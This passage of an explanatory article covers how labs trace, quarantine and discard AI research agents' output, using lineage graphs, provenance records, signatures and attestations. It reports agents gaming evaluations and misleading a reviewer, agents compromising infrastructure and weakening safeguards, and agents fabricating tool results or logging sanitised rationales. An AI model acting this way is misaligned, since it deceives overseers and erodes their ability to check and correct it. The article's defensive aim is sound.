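# Tracking, Quarantining and Discarding the Output of AI Research Agents

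## What research agents produce and why it may have to be discarded

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A researcher gives it a goal, such as finding out why a training run has stalled. The agent then reads files, writes and runs programs, examines the output and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. This work produces artifacts, which are any stored products of research. Most are code, datasets, experimental results or model weights (the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves), but agents also write reports.

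Some of this output is wrong, and some comes from agents that nobody should have trusted with the task. The people in charge may learn this only after colleagues and other agents have built on the work. They then have to trace where the bad artifact went, stop using everything that depends on it, and repair what they can. How hard that is depends on what records they kept and whether they kept the agent's output separate until someone had checked it.

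### How much agents now produce

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often the company's in-house agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

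Agents also produce a large volume of output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) cites the same report's average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of agent activity, which nobody can read through as it happens. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". People also contribute to much of the output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier round of OpenAI's measurements, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

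These rates don't measure how much of the finished work is wrong. When a task visibly fails, the researcher discards the attempt and little is lost. Mistakes in work that looks finished do more harm, because other people build on it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten alignment failures. These are faults of language models such as deception, sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The study came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

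Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read what the others had posted, chose a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. A monitoring model read the code. If it approved, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b* the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

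closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The optimum is 1, so a model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its starting value. By this measure, the best method closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

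A single method could therefore leave behind all four kinds of artifact: a program, training data, a set of weights and a score. Chen and colleagues pooled 1,601 methods, far too many for a person to check by rerunning them. In 74% of the methods, the training data drew on text that the small model had generated, so the model's own output influenced its weights.

The agents also borrowed from one another. Each result appeared on a shared forum with a snapshot of the code, which any agent could extend. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence because each condition was run only once, but it suggests, as one would expect, that borrowing helps. Borrowing also carries one agent's mistakes into another agent's work.

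Nor is this output that a lab would happily do without. On all seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of search on average. (The comparison flatters the agents. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.)

After each run, a second monitor checked the agents' full working records and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would produce a higher score. In 10 it had built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan; some cases fit more than one category. A lucky resubmission spoils only the score, not the code or the weights. Training data that imitates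 the test spoils the dataset, and therefore also the weights trained on it and their score.

Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged work, and none of it became a method that they reported. But the work was flagged only after the run had ended, so during the run the other four agents could see the code and score of any flagged method that had reached the forum. Dropping 39 methods is easy, but finding out which of the remaining 1,562 drew on them requires a record of what each agent borrowed.

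### Why stopping the agent is not enough

Halting an AI agent stops it from producing new artifacts but does not affect those already in a code repository or mixed into another model's training data. If those artifacts stay in use, the halt has corrected little, though people who want to keep AI systems correctable tend to think first about whether someone can notice that a system is misbehaving and switch it off.

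On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the container service that it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure; as Help Net Security reports, some of the training later resumed. Such a shutdown keeps the agents from doing more, but it does not identify the files they had already touched. In October OpenAI published a report on another incident, in which, according to EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Switching off those two agents would not restore the safeguards. An engineer has to find and undo the edits, and then someone should recheck whatever passed through the safeguards while they were weakened.

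Research output can also be discarded quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI, which cites the project's revision history. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Such errors are easier to trace in mathematics because a proof normally cites the earlier results it relies on, so a reader who finds an error can identify the later results it affects. Tracing is harder with model weights, because nobody can tell from the file which datasets went into it.

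### Judging the output and judging the process

A decision to discard a piece of work can be based on the work itself or on the process that produced it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, draws this distinction in an essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. His example is a string theory textbook by a group of professors, where the question is whether the book is accurate. An output-focused evaluation looks at the book, while a process-focused evaluation looks at how it was produced, such as who the professors are and how carefully they worked. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

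People usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do decent work, so evaluating their process takes little extra effort. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, which makes checking the output more important. Output checks work best where a crisp number measures success, fairly well in ordinary experimental science, and poorly in conceptual work, where the only test is for people to think and argue about it. Where these checks are weaker, people have to rely more on evidence about the process, which comes from how the AI behaves in cases they can check and from its internal workings. An AI that was secretly working against its overseers could distort that evidence as well.

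Carlsmith mainly asks how far to trust work that AIs will do, but the same distinction applies to work they have already done. Suppose a lab learns that one of its agents has been sabotaging data-cleaning tasks. The lab now knows that the process was unreliable, but not which files are affected. To act on this, it needs a list of everything the agent made and everything that others then made from it. The lab can build this list from provenance, the record of where an artifact came from: who or what made it, when, from which inputs and by which process.

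One can object that judging output by the process that produced it is too crude, because a bad process can yield good work. Resubmitting the 26 models in the August study, for example, did not make them worse models. When a check of the output itself is strong enough, it seems right to let that check decide. OpenAI released formal versions of many of its October proofs, and a program can check these line by line, so it hardly matters what wrote them. But if a data-cleaning script's faults might show up only in a few odd records, distrust of its author is a good reason to pull the script before anyone has found a bug.

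### An example with eleven artifacts

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. An agent writes a script, S1, that cleans raw data. A lab runs S1 on human-collected data, D0, to get a cleaned dataset, D1, and trains a model, M1, on D1. M1 then generates a new dataset, D2, and the lab trains a second model, M2, on D2 together with more human data, H1. The lab also uses S1 and M1 to measure an experimental result, R1. Another group, working independently and without any of these tools, obtains a result, R2, that bears on the same claim. A human author cites both results in a report, P, and a human programmer builds code, C, on S1. Somebody then finds a fault in S1.

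| Artifact | What it is | Direct inputs | Status once the fault is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Cleaning script by an agent | none | faulty |
| D0 | Raw data from people | none | clean |
| D1 | Cleaned dataset | S1, D0 | suspect |
| M1 | Model | D1 | suspect |
| D2 | Dataset that M1 generated | M1 | suspect |
| H1 | Further data from people | none | clean |
| M2 | Model | D2, H1 | suspect |
| R1 | Experimental result | S1, M1 | suspect |
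| R2 | Independent human result | none of the above | clean |
| P | Report by a human author | R1, R2 | suspect |
| C | Code by a human programmer | S1 | suspect |

A lineage graph shows each artifact as a point, with an arrow from every input to whatever was made from it. An artifact's descendants are all the points reachable from it by following the arrows. M2 is a descendant of the script S1, although it is four steps away and its makers may never have heard of S1. S1 has seven descendants, and each now carries a taint, a mark showing that an artifact, or something it descends from, is suspect. Taint spreads only in the direction of the arrows. H1 was an input to a suspect model and R2 to a suspect report, but neither becomes suspect as a result. D0 is also clean, so the lab can start again from it. If the lab had lost confidence in the agent as well as the script, it would have to begin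 the search from everything that agent ever wrote.

A suspect artifact may still be correct. If the programmer reused only a part of S1 that the fault does not affect, C is fine. The claim in P may also be true, since R2 supports it independently. People can use taint to find the artifacts that need checking, but they still have to judge each case.

Chen and colleagues did something close to the path from M1 through D2 to M2, in which one model's output becomes training data for another. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours had some 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

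The lab in the example could have avoided much of the trouble by checking S1 first. Vetting is the set of checks that an artifact must pass before others may rely on it. Until it passes, the artifact belongs in quarantine, where people can examine it but trusted work cannot depend on it. Promotion moves it from quarantine into trusted use. The August study had a modest version of this process. The monitor's approval applied to one exact version of the code, any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator did not score a method without one.

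Research output can pass a check that is too insensitive to detect its flaws. The same study disqualified methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but its test sets of 200 to 300 questions could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning method passed even though it lowered the score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the ten failures.

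If a bad artifact gets through anyway, the most thorough remedy is exact removal, which means reaching the state that would have existed if nobody had ever used the artifact. This is easy for D1, because the lab can write a sound script and run it on D0. It is harder for M1, because training has already spread the data's effect through the weights, where removal is hardest, so deleting D1 leaves M1 unchanged. The lab would have to retrain M1 from scratch, use it to generate a new D2, and retrain M2 on the new D2 and H1. It could then repeat the measurement behind R1. Until then, P can omit R1 and rest its claim on R2 alone.

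## Recording how each artifact was made

The lab in the invented example could list its seven suspect artifacts because it knew the direct inputs of each. A real lab has to record those inputs as it works, because nobody can determine them from a finished dataset or a file of weights.

### The PROV vocabulary

PROV is a widely used vocabulary for such records, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a standard in 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process such as a training run, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. Agents in this sense include people, such as the engineer who starts a job, as well as AI research agents.

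A handful of relations link the three classes. In the example, the record for the script S1, the cleaned dataset D1 and the model M1 would look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | was generated by | run 1 (writing the script) |
| run 1 | was associated with | the research agent |
| run 2 (cleaning) | used | S1 |
| run 2 | used | D0 |
| run 2 | was associated with | an engineer |
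| D1 | was generated by | run 2 |
| D1 | was derived from | D0 |
| run 3 (training) | used | D1 |
| run 3 | was associated with | an engineer |
| M1 | was generated by | run 3 |
| M1 | was derived from | D1 |

PROV's links point from a product back to its origins, so the lineage graph is the same network with the arrows turned round.

The relations a lab records determine whether it can trace D1 back to the faulty script, S1. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, reserves "derivation" for cases where one artifact's content was transformed into another's. By that definition, D1 derives from D0 but not from S1, which the cleaning run merely used. A lab that recorded only derivations would have a chain from D0 to D1 to M1, with S1 missing. To link S1 to D1, it would also need to record that run 2 used S1 and generated D1.

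### Adding prompts and model calls

PROV has no specific way to represent a prompt or a language model's response. Souza and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extended it to include both. In their extension, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use is an activity that may be "informed by" one or more model calls. Each call is linked to the prompt and model it used and to the response it generated. The record includes the model's name, provider and settings.

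For S1, this would replace the entry "run 1" with the tool that wrote the file, the model calls that led to it, and the input and output text of those calls. If the lab found that a misleading prompt caused the fault, it could look for other scripts that came from the same prompt.

A lab has to keep the model's reply as well as the prompt and settings that produced it. It can often regenerate a dataset by rerunning a sound script, but it can't count on regenerating a model's reply. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, point out that the same prompt and settings may produce different text the next time, and that many models are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect them.

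Souza and colleagues' software records all this without any action by the agent. Once a programmer adds one line above a Python function, the software stores the function's inputs and outputs each time the function runs. A wrapper around the language model stores prompts and replies in the same way. The first version stored only the agent's name and ID, although the scheme can also hold the versions of models and tools.

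Souza and colleagues tried this recording method on a simulated metal 3D-printing workflow. After each printed layer, a physics model predicts how various control settings would affect the layers ahead, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect every layer above it. The researchers demonstrated that a user could start from an odd decision at layer 2 and retrieve the prompt and reply behind it. They did not measure how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the work.

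### Lineage at an AI company

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes lineage tracking at a much larger scale. Poolside, which builds language models for coding, trained the two Laguna models in an internal system it calls the Model Factory.

To start a run there, researchers write its inputs and settings as code files in a single shared repository, then register the configuration and launch the job from a command line or a web page. The run gets a unique ID, and each output goes into storage as an asset with links to the assets it depends on. Dagster, a program for coordinating data pipelines, holds the resulting graph and serves as the control plane, the one place from which people start and inspect runs.

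Researchers can follow the graph in both directions. They can trace a deployed model, an evaluation result or a checkpoint back to the training run behind it. The training text for the Laguna models came to more than 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which software packed into large files, or shards, before training. Poolside can also trace a single token in a shard back through the removal of duplicates, the filtering and any rewriting by a model to the document it came from.

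Poolside's AI agents work through the same control plane. They design and run ablations (experiments that change one component to see what it contributes), monitor and debug runs, and analyse results. An ablation that an agent launches is therefore logged the same way as a researcher's, with an ID and a list of dependencies.

Poolside presents lineage mainly as a way to speed up research, because anyone can find a colleague's experiment and branch off from it. This is a good sign for the quality of the records, since people tend to skip paperwork that serves only a future emergency, and here starting a job creates the record automatically. But the lineage covers only what goes through the control plane. Judging how well it would serve in a recall would also require knowing how many artifacts have an unbroken trail, which the ability to trace a given token doesn't show.

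### Claims, verdicts and failed attempts

A lineage of files can show that report P used result R1, but not which sentence depends on R1, who accepted that sentence, or what the agent tried first and abandoned.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. An automated research system called The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed for training. Its method increased computation by 23% and running time by 18%, but it also raised accuracy, and the system reported better "training efficiency". The logs showed what code had run but not how the system came to count higher accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators spent hours working that out.

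Rasheed and colleagues propose claim-level auditability, where every important claim in an agent's report links to its evidence. Two other proposals from the same year overlap with theirs. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research systems log artifacts, claims and judgments as separate items. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the scientific paper with an "agent-native research artifact", a package of arguments, code, evidence and a record of what failed.

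| Proposal | What goes into the log | Who writes it, and when | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Artifact versions, the steps between them, claims with their evidence, evaluators' verdicts, human interventions | The research system, as each event happens | Nothing yet; they propose tests with auditors and reviewers |
| Liu and colleagues | Decisions, experiments, dead ends, changes of direction, claims, rules of thumb, raw observations | The coding agent, at the end of each session | How well other agents answer questions about the work, reproduce it and extend it |
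| Rasheed and colleagues | Sources, reasoning steps and claims, with links such as "supports" and "contradicts" | The agent, while it is putting its report together | Three of their four metrics, in a worked example |

Yin and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a draft that wrongly reports a score of 87.4. One step extracts the sentence as a claim with its own ID and links it to the metrics file of the seventh run. A checking program finds 84.7 in that file and logs a failure. When someone corrects the draft, the log gains a new entry and keeps the old ones. The log also records each verdict with the version of the checker that gave it. After two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safeguards, an engineer could have used such a record to find everything that the weakened version had approved.

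Rasheed and colleagues define three of their metrics as fractions:

coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims

soundness = citations where the source really supports the claim / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports / all such conflicts

For soundness, each pair of claim and source gets a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and the pair counts if its score passes a threshold. The fourth metric, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. In the paper's example, an agent answers a question from four sources with three claims. Coverage is 0.33 when the agent goes straight from sources to claims and 1.0 when it lays out the steps between. The example illustrates the metrics but doesn't show that real agents would score this well.

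Only Liu and colleagues tested whether richer records are useful. Agents given the new package answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the ordinary paper and its code. They also scored higher at reproducing results from 15 papers, with 64.4% against 57.4%. When asked to improve on earlier work, they made faster early progress on all five problems but finished ahead on only three. On the other two, they seem to have followed the record's suggestions too closely.

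These results are limited evidence about live recording, because Liu and colleagues compiled the tested packages afterwards, without using the session-by-session recorder. They drew on papers, code, logs of earlier agent runs and experts' checklists of what a reproduction needs. The packages also held information that the comparison agents never saw. On questions about failed attempts, agents with the packages scored 81.4% and the comparison agents scored 15.7%, which shows that keeping such information is useful, whatever the format.

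A carefully documented ordinary folder may work nearly as well as a structured format. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents a workbench for AI-assisted research, describes a test session with a wrong first version, a reviewed correction, a later unreviewed revision, and a planned step that never ran. The workbench's export format kept all four distinct. So did a well-documented plain folder, which supplied evidence for all seven of the study's questions. A structured format is probably worth using when a program has to search thousands of artifacts and no person will read the notes.

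### How fine the record should be

Wang and colleagues list levels of detail for recording, from a whole run through single steps, tool calls and their parameters to claims and individual tokens. They rank the token level as the most resource-intensive. A lab that wants to be able to discard bad output mostly has to choose whether to track files, records within a file, or claims.

Suppose that S1's fault corrupted 500 of the million rows in D1, and that someone later drew 1,000 rows at random to make a small test set. The chance that the test set contains no corrupted row is about (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or 61%. If the lab has a record for every row, it can look up the sampled rows and, more often than not, clear the test set immediately. If it has only one record for the whole file, the test set is suspect and someone has to recheck it. Across hundreds of small artifacts, this means a lot of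 unnecessary checking, and people who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

Row-level records help less with M1, which trained on all million rows, including every corrupted one. The lab could at least use them to see that the fault affected 0.05% of the training data, which matters when it decides whether to retrain. For a report, it is more useful to keep records by claim. With only a file-level record, the lab would have to treat all of P as suspect, but a claim-level record shows that the sentence in question also relies on R2.

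The storage needed depends heavily on how the lab organises the record. If a pointer takes 8 bytes, linking each of Laguna's 30 trillion tokens to its source separately would take 240 terabytes. If documents average 1,000 tokens, storing one pointer per document, plus the position where the document starts, would take about 480 gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the space. (The pointer size and document length are invented for illustration.) The lab could still trace any token as long as each document stays in one piece. Processing steps that merge or rewrite documents take up more space because each needs its own links.

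Yin and colleagues suggest recording an ID and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for most artifacts, detailed evidence links for selected claims, and more when an audit requires it. They consider how much detail to record the hardest open question in their proposal, since each field would need its own conventions about what to include. Recording less saves money, but a lab can't add the missing detail later unless it can rerun the work.

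Coarse records can also hide a dependency. If the log shows only that run 3 used "cleaned.csv", and an engineer has overwritten that file twice since, nobody can tell which version M1 was trained on. This is why Yin and colleagues give every version its own ID. Similarly, in the workbench in *AIPOCH Open-Science*, approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

### Where recording fails

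Any such record covers only the steps that pass through the recording software. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August survey of systems that automate research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a manual edit or a tool call outside the instrumented harness leaves no trace in the graph. The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. For example, if an engineer repairs a few rows of D1 with a quick one-off script from a terminal, the resulting dataset has a recorded history that looks complete but omits the repair. This is worse than an obvious gap, because a search will return an answer and nobody will know to look further.

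Copying also breaks the trail. If the programmer in the example pasted a function from S1 into C, the version history would show a human author and no link to S1. Pasted prose loses its source in the same way. Many journals now ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but a line such as "a language model was used for editing" doesn't identify the affected passages, and Binkyte and colleagues observe that it can't be verified. They propose that authors keep the prompts, the outputs and a trace of their own edits. That seems reasonable for a single paper, but it depends on whoever pastes the text remembering where it came from.

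A result can shape a project without becoming an input to any file, as when a researcher reads in a chat that an agent's experiment failed and drops a line of work. Liu and colleagues' recorder could catch this, because it goes through the conversation at the end of a session and logs changes of direction along with what triggered them, but it would miss the same remark if it were made over lunch.

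One remedy is to log everything that an agent or a person opens, but this would count too many things as inputs. If every forum post that an agent opened in the August study by Chen and colleagues counted as an input, a single flagged method could taint almost every later method in the same run. *AIPOCH Open-Science* distinguishes three things that a simple log would merge: a file attached to a request, a file that the software opened, and a file that the computation actually depended on. As Wang and colleagues explain, a log can't show whether an input made a difference. Someone has to infer that, for example by replaying the step without the input, and doing this for 1,601 methods would take a lot of computing.

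Logs that the agent writes about itself are the remaining weakness. Wang and colleagues grade records by their origin. Instrumented records come from the software around the agent, inferred ones from a later judgment by a person or a model, and declared ones from the agent's own account. They rank declared records weakest, because a model may cite a passage it never used or act on a stored note it never mentions. Ding and colleagues add that an agent may log a sanitised rationale while acting on something else. They also describe agents that skip a tool call and make up its result. The agent's own log would list that call, but a log kept by the harness would have no entry for it.

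This is a problem for the reasoning steps in Rasheed and colleagues' graphs and for Liu and colleagues' session recorder, because both depend on what the agent reports. Events in the session recorder do carry a label showing whether the user or the AI originated them, and an AI's suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it, but the agent applies the labels. It seems better to have the harness record which files and tools were involved, and to keep the agent's explanation next to that record, marked as the agent's own account. Someone could still alter the log later unless the harness signs its entries.

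### How much published systems disclose

Ding and colleagues examined what 24 runnable research systems make public:

| Released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that a second run can repeat them. Without seeds or traces, an outsider who has the code can't tell which run produced a result or what went into it. Prompts can also affect results greatly; the survey cites work in which changing only the formatting of a prompt moved scores by up to 76 points.

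Ding and colleagues conclude that the tools for recording provenance are mature, but that agents seldom use them in a way that lets an outsider check the result. They argue that this is because nothing forces an agent to produce a complete and faithful record. They base this conclusion on their judgment of the literature, whereas the table reports a count. The count is also limited, because one person did the main coding and nobody tested whether the released code runs. A second coder, who saw only abstracts, agreed in nine cases out of ten on whether artifacts had been released.

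The survey also covers only what developers publish, and a developer may hold much fuller records than it releases. A company like Poolside can search its own graph when it finds a fault. But an outside group that has built on a released model or dataset has only what the developer published, which for 15 of these 24 systems includes neither seeds nor traces.

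## Proving that the records are true and marking what an AI wrote

A lineage record is useful only if nobody has tampered with it and whoever made it was in a position to know what it records. Software developers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because strangers write many of the parts of an ordinary program. They built safeguards for the software supply chain, which is every step from writing code to installing it on a user's machine. Most of these safeguards also work for datasets and model weights.

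### Hashes and signatures

A file's content hash, or fingerprint, has the same length whatever the file's size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the lab in the invented example recorded the hash of its cleaned dataset, D1, an engineer can recompute the hash a year later and compare the two to detect any change to the file.

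*Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a post by a Debian developer on the blog Optimized by Otto, describes a real check of xz, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. The developer hashed the copies of release 5.8.1 from Debian, a Linux distribution, and from the xz project, then compared both with the hash in Debian's signed package description. All three matched. A mismatch would not have proved tampering, since Debian sometimes repackages source code, for example to leave out files with unsuitable licences. In the same audit, Debian's packaging files differed from the maintainer's repository by one timestamp, which was less than five minutes off because of an innocent mistake. A person has to investigate such differences because a hash comparison can't distinguish a mistake from an attack.

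Hashes also fail against a forger who can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Without the private key, a forger can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

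The remaining problem is knowing whose key made the signature. When the developer checked xz 5.8.1, the software reported a good signature in the name of the project's lead developer, then warned that nothing showed the key belonged to that person. As Optimized by Otto explains, the check proves only that some key signed this content. Connecting the key to a person requires another source, such as the key fingerprint on the project's website.

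### Attestations and build levels

A signature on the model M1 would show who signed the weights, but not how they were made. To show that, a lab needs an attestation, a signed statement that a given process made a given artifact from given inputs. A widely used format comes from in-toto, an open framework that began at New York University. An in-toto attestation contains hashes of a step's inputs and outputs, along with a description of the step.

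The owner of a project can also sign a layout, which lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. A checking program compares the statements with the layout and with one another. For example, the hash recorded for the cleaning step's output must match the hash recorded for the training step's input, which stops a forger from swapping D1 for another file between the two steps. Comparing the statements with the layout exposes anyone who skips a required test or performs a step without permission.

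An attestation's value depends on how easily someone could fake it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this in four build levels. It takes a description of the build and gives the user a provenance record and a level that indicates how far to trust that record.

| Build level | What the builder must do | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Supply a record of how it made the artifact | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
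| 2 | Build on a hosted service that writes and signs the record | Changes to the artifact or the record after the build |
| 3 | Also isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps | Forgery from inside the build, or by another build on the same service |

Even level 3 does not guarantee a complete list of inputs. The service must record every setting the user controls, but it need only make its best effort to record the files fetched during a build. This is a serious gap for a recall, because a training script could download an extra dataset halfway through and leave a valid record that omits it. A lab can close most of the gap by cutting off network access during the run, so the script can reach only the inputs declared at the start.

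### Public logs and reproducible builds

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it, and a dishonest signer can secretly give one customer a different file from everyone else. Sigstore, an open signing project, makes both harder to hide. A signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a temporary key to that account. The signer uses the key once, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. There is no long-lived key to steal, and other people can see every signature made in the signer's name.

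The log's operator can't easily rewrite the log either. Software hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. Changing an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could notice. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash per level, or log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

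A log like this exposes a forgery but doesn't prevent it, so somebody has to watch the entries. An AI company that doesn't want its project names made public could keep the log private and publish only the root from time to time. That would reveal nothing about the entries but would stop the company from changing past entries unnoticed.

None of this helps if an attacker controls the build machine, which will then sign false statements with a genuine key. Reproducible builds defend against this. The same source code, tools and instructions produce a bit-for-bit identical file on any machine, so several groups can build the program separately and compare hashes. An attacker would have to compromise all of their machines to avoid detection. Developers first have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

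The lab could check D1 by rerunning the cleaning script, S1, on the raw data, D0. M1 is much harder to check. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and because computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over a long training run, such differences can grow. Engineers can often force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but the check still takes as much computing as the original training. For large models, people will therefore mostly have to trust the service that ran the training.

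### An attestation for M1

Here is what that service might sign when it finishes training M1. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Artifact | M1 weights, hash 7c1e… |
| Input data | D1, hash 4a90… |
| Training code | The lab's repository at commit e21b… |
| Settings | Configuration file, hash 93d7… |
| Builder | The lab's training service |
| Run | Run 3, with start and finish times |
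| Signature | Made with the training service's private key over all the fields above |

Before a colleague uses M1, software can check this statement in four steps:

1. It hashes the weights and compares the result with 7c1e…, which catches a swapped or altered file.
2. It checks the signature with the training service's public key, which catches any edit to the statement.
3. It looks up the builder in the lab's list of approved builders, which catches a model that someone trained on a private machine.
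4. It finds the attestation for the file with hash 4a90… and repeats the process on D1, whose inputs are S1 and D0.

When somebody finds the fault in S1, the lab can search its attestations for S1's hash. The search will also find runs that used a renamed copy of the script, since renaming a file doesn't change its hash. It will miss runs that used a copy differing by even one character, because that copy has a different hash.

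The signing key has to belong to the training service, not to the agent that requested the run. If the agent held the key, it could train M1 on some other dataset and sign a statement naming D1. The valid signature would prove only that the agent had made the claim, so the record would be no more reliable than the agent's own log. Even an agent that wasn't hostile could sign a false statement if it misread a file path or was tricked by instructions in a web page. The training service can hash the files as it loads them, so its signed statement can identify the data it actually loaded.

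Keeping the key elsewhere isn't enough if the agent can edit the service. This is a practical concern, as OpenAI has reported that two coding agents weakened its safeguards. The agent will also often write the training code, which runs inside the service. Level 3 of SLSA therefore requires the key to be kept out of reach of the build's own steps, since they could be hostile.

A valid signature proves where an artifact came from, but not that it is good. In the example, every signature on S1, D1 and M1 would have been valid on the day somebody found the fault. The backdoored xz releases of 2024 also had valid signatures, because one of the project's maintainers signed them. Attestations let a lab locate bad work and show that nobody has swapped it, but the lab still has to discover that the work is bad.

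### Signing models and listing their ingredients

A large model usually consists of many files, and a forger might replace only one of them, such as the file used to split text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A recipient's software recomputes the hashes and reports any file changed, added or removed since signing. Signers can use Sigstore or their own keys.

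The signature protects a model on its way from the developer to the user, but it doesn't record what the developer trained the model on. It also doesn't carry over to modified versions, because fine-tuning M1 or compressing it by rounding its weights produces files with new hashes. Unless the person who modified M1 writes an attestation naming it as an input, an outsider can only try to infer the relationship by testing the two models.

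A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model. Two established software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models. SPDX added an AI profile in version 3.0, and CycloneDX has a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM). SPDX can record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset, which is the kind of link a lineage graph needs. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists CycloneDX among the available tools and gives advice on using hashes and digital signatures.

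The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* says both are inventories for lawyers and security auditors and are often too complex for a single researcher. It introduces a simpler AI Declaration Format, a short file in which people state how they used AI on a project. A checking tool catches contradictions, such as a declaration of no AI use that lists three models.

The post's declaration names Gemini 3.1 as the model, rates the text "mostly human" and lists the rating method as self-reported. A bill of materials that its author types in by hand is also self-reported, which is a weakness. It seems better for the training service to generate the list from the files it loaded and then sign it. A project-wide declaration, like the disclosure lines that journals ask for, is also too coarse for a recall.

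### The Linux kernel's mark for AI-written code

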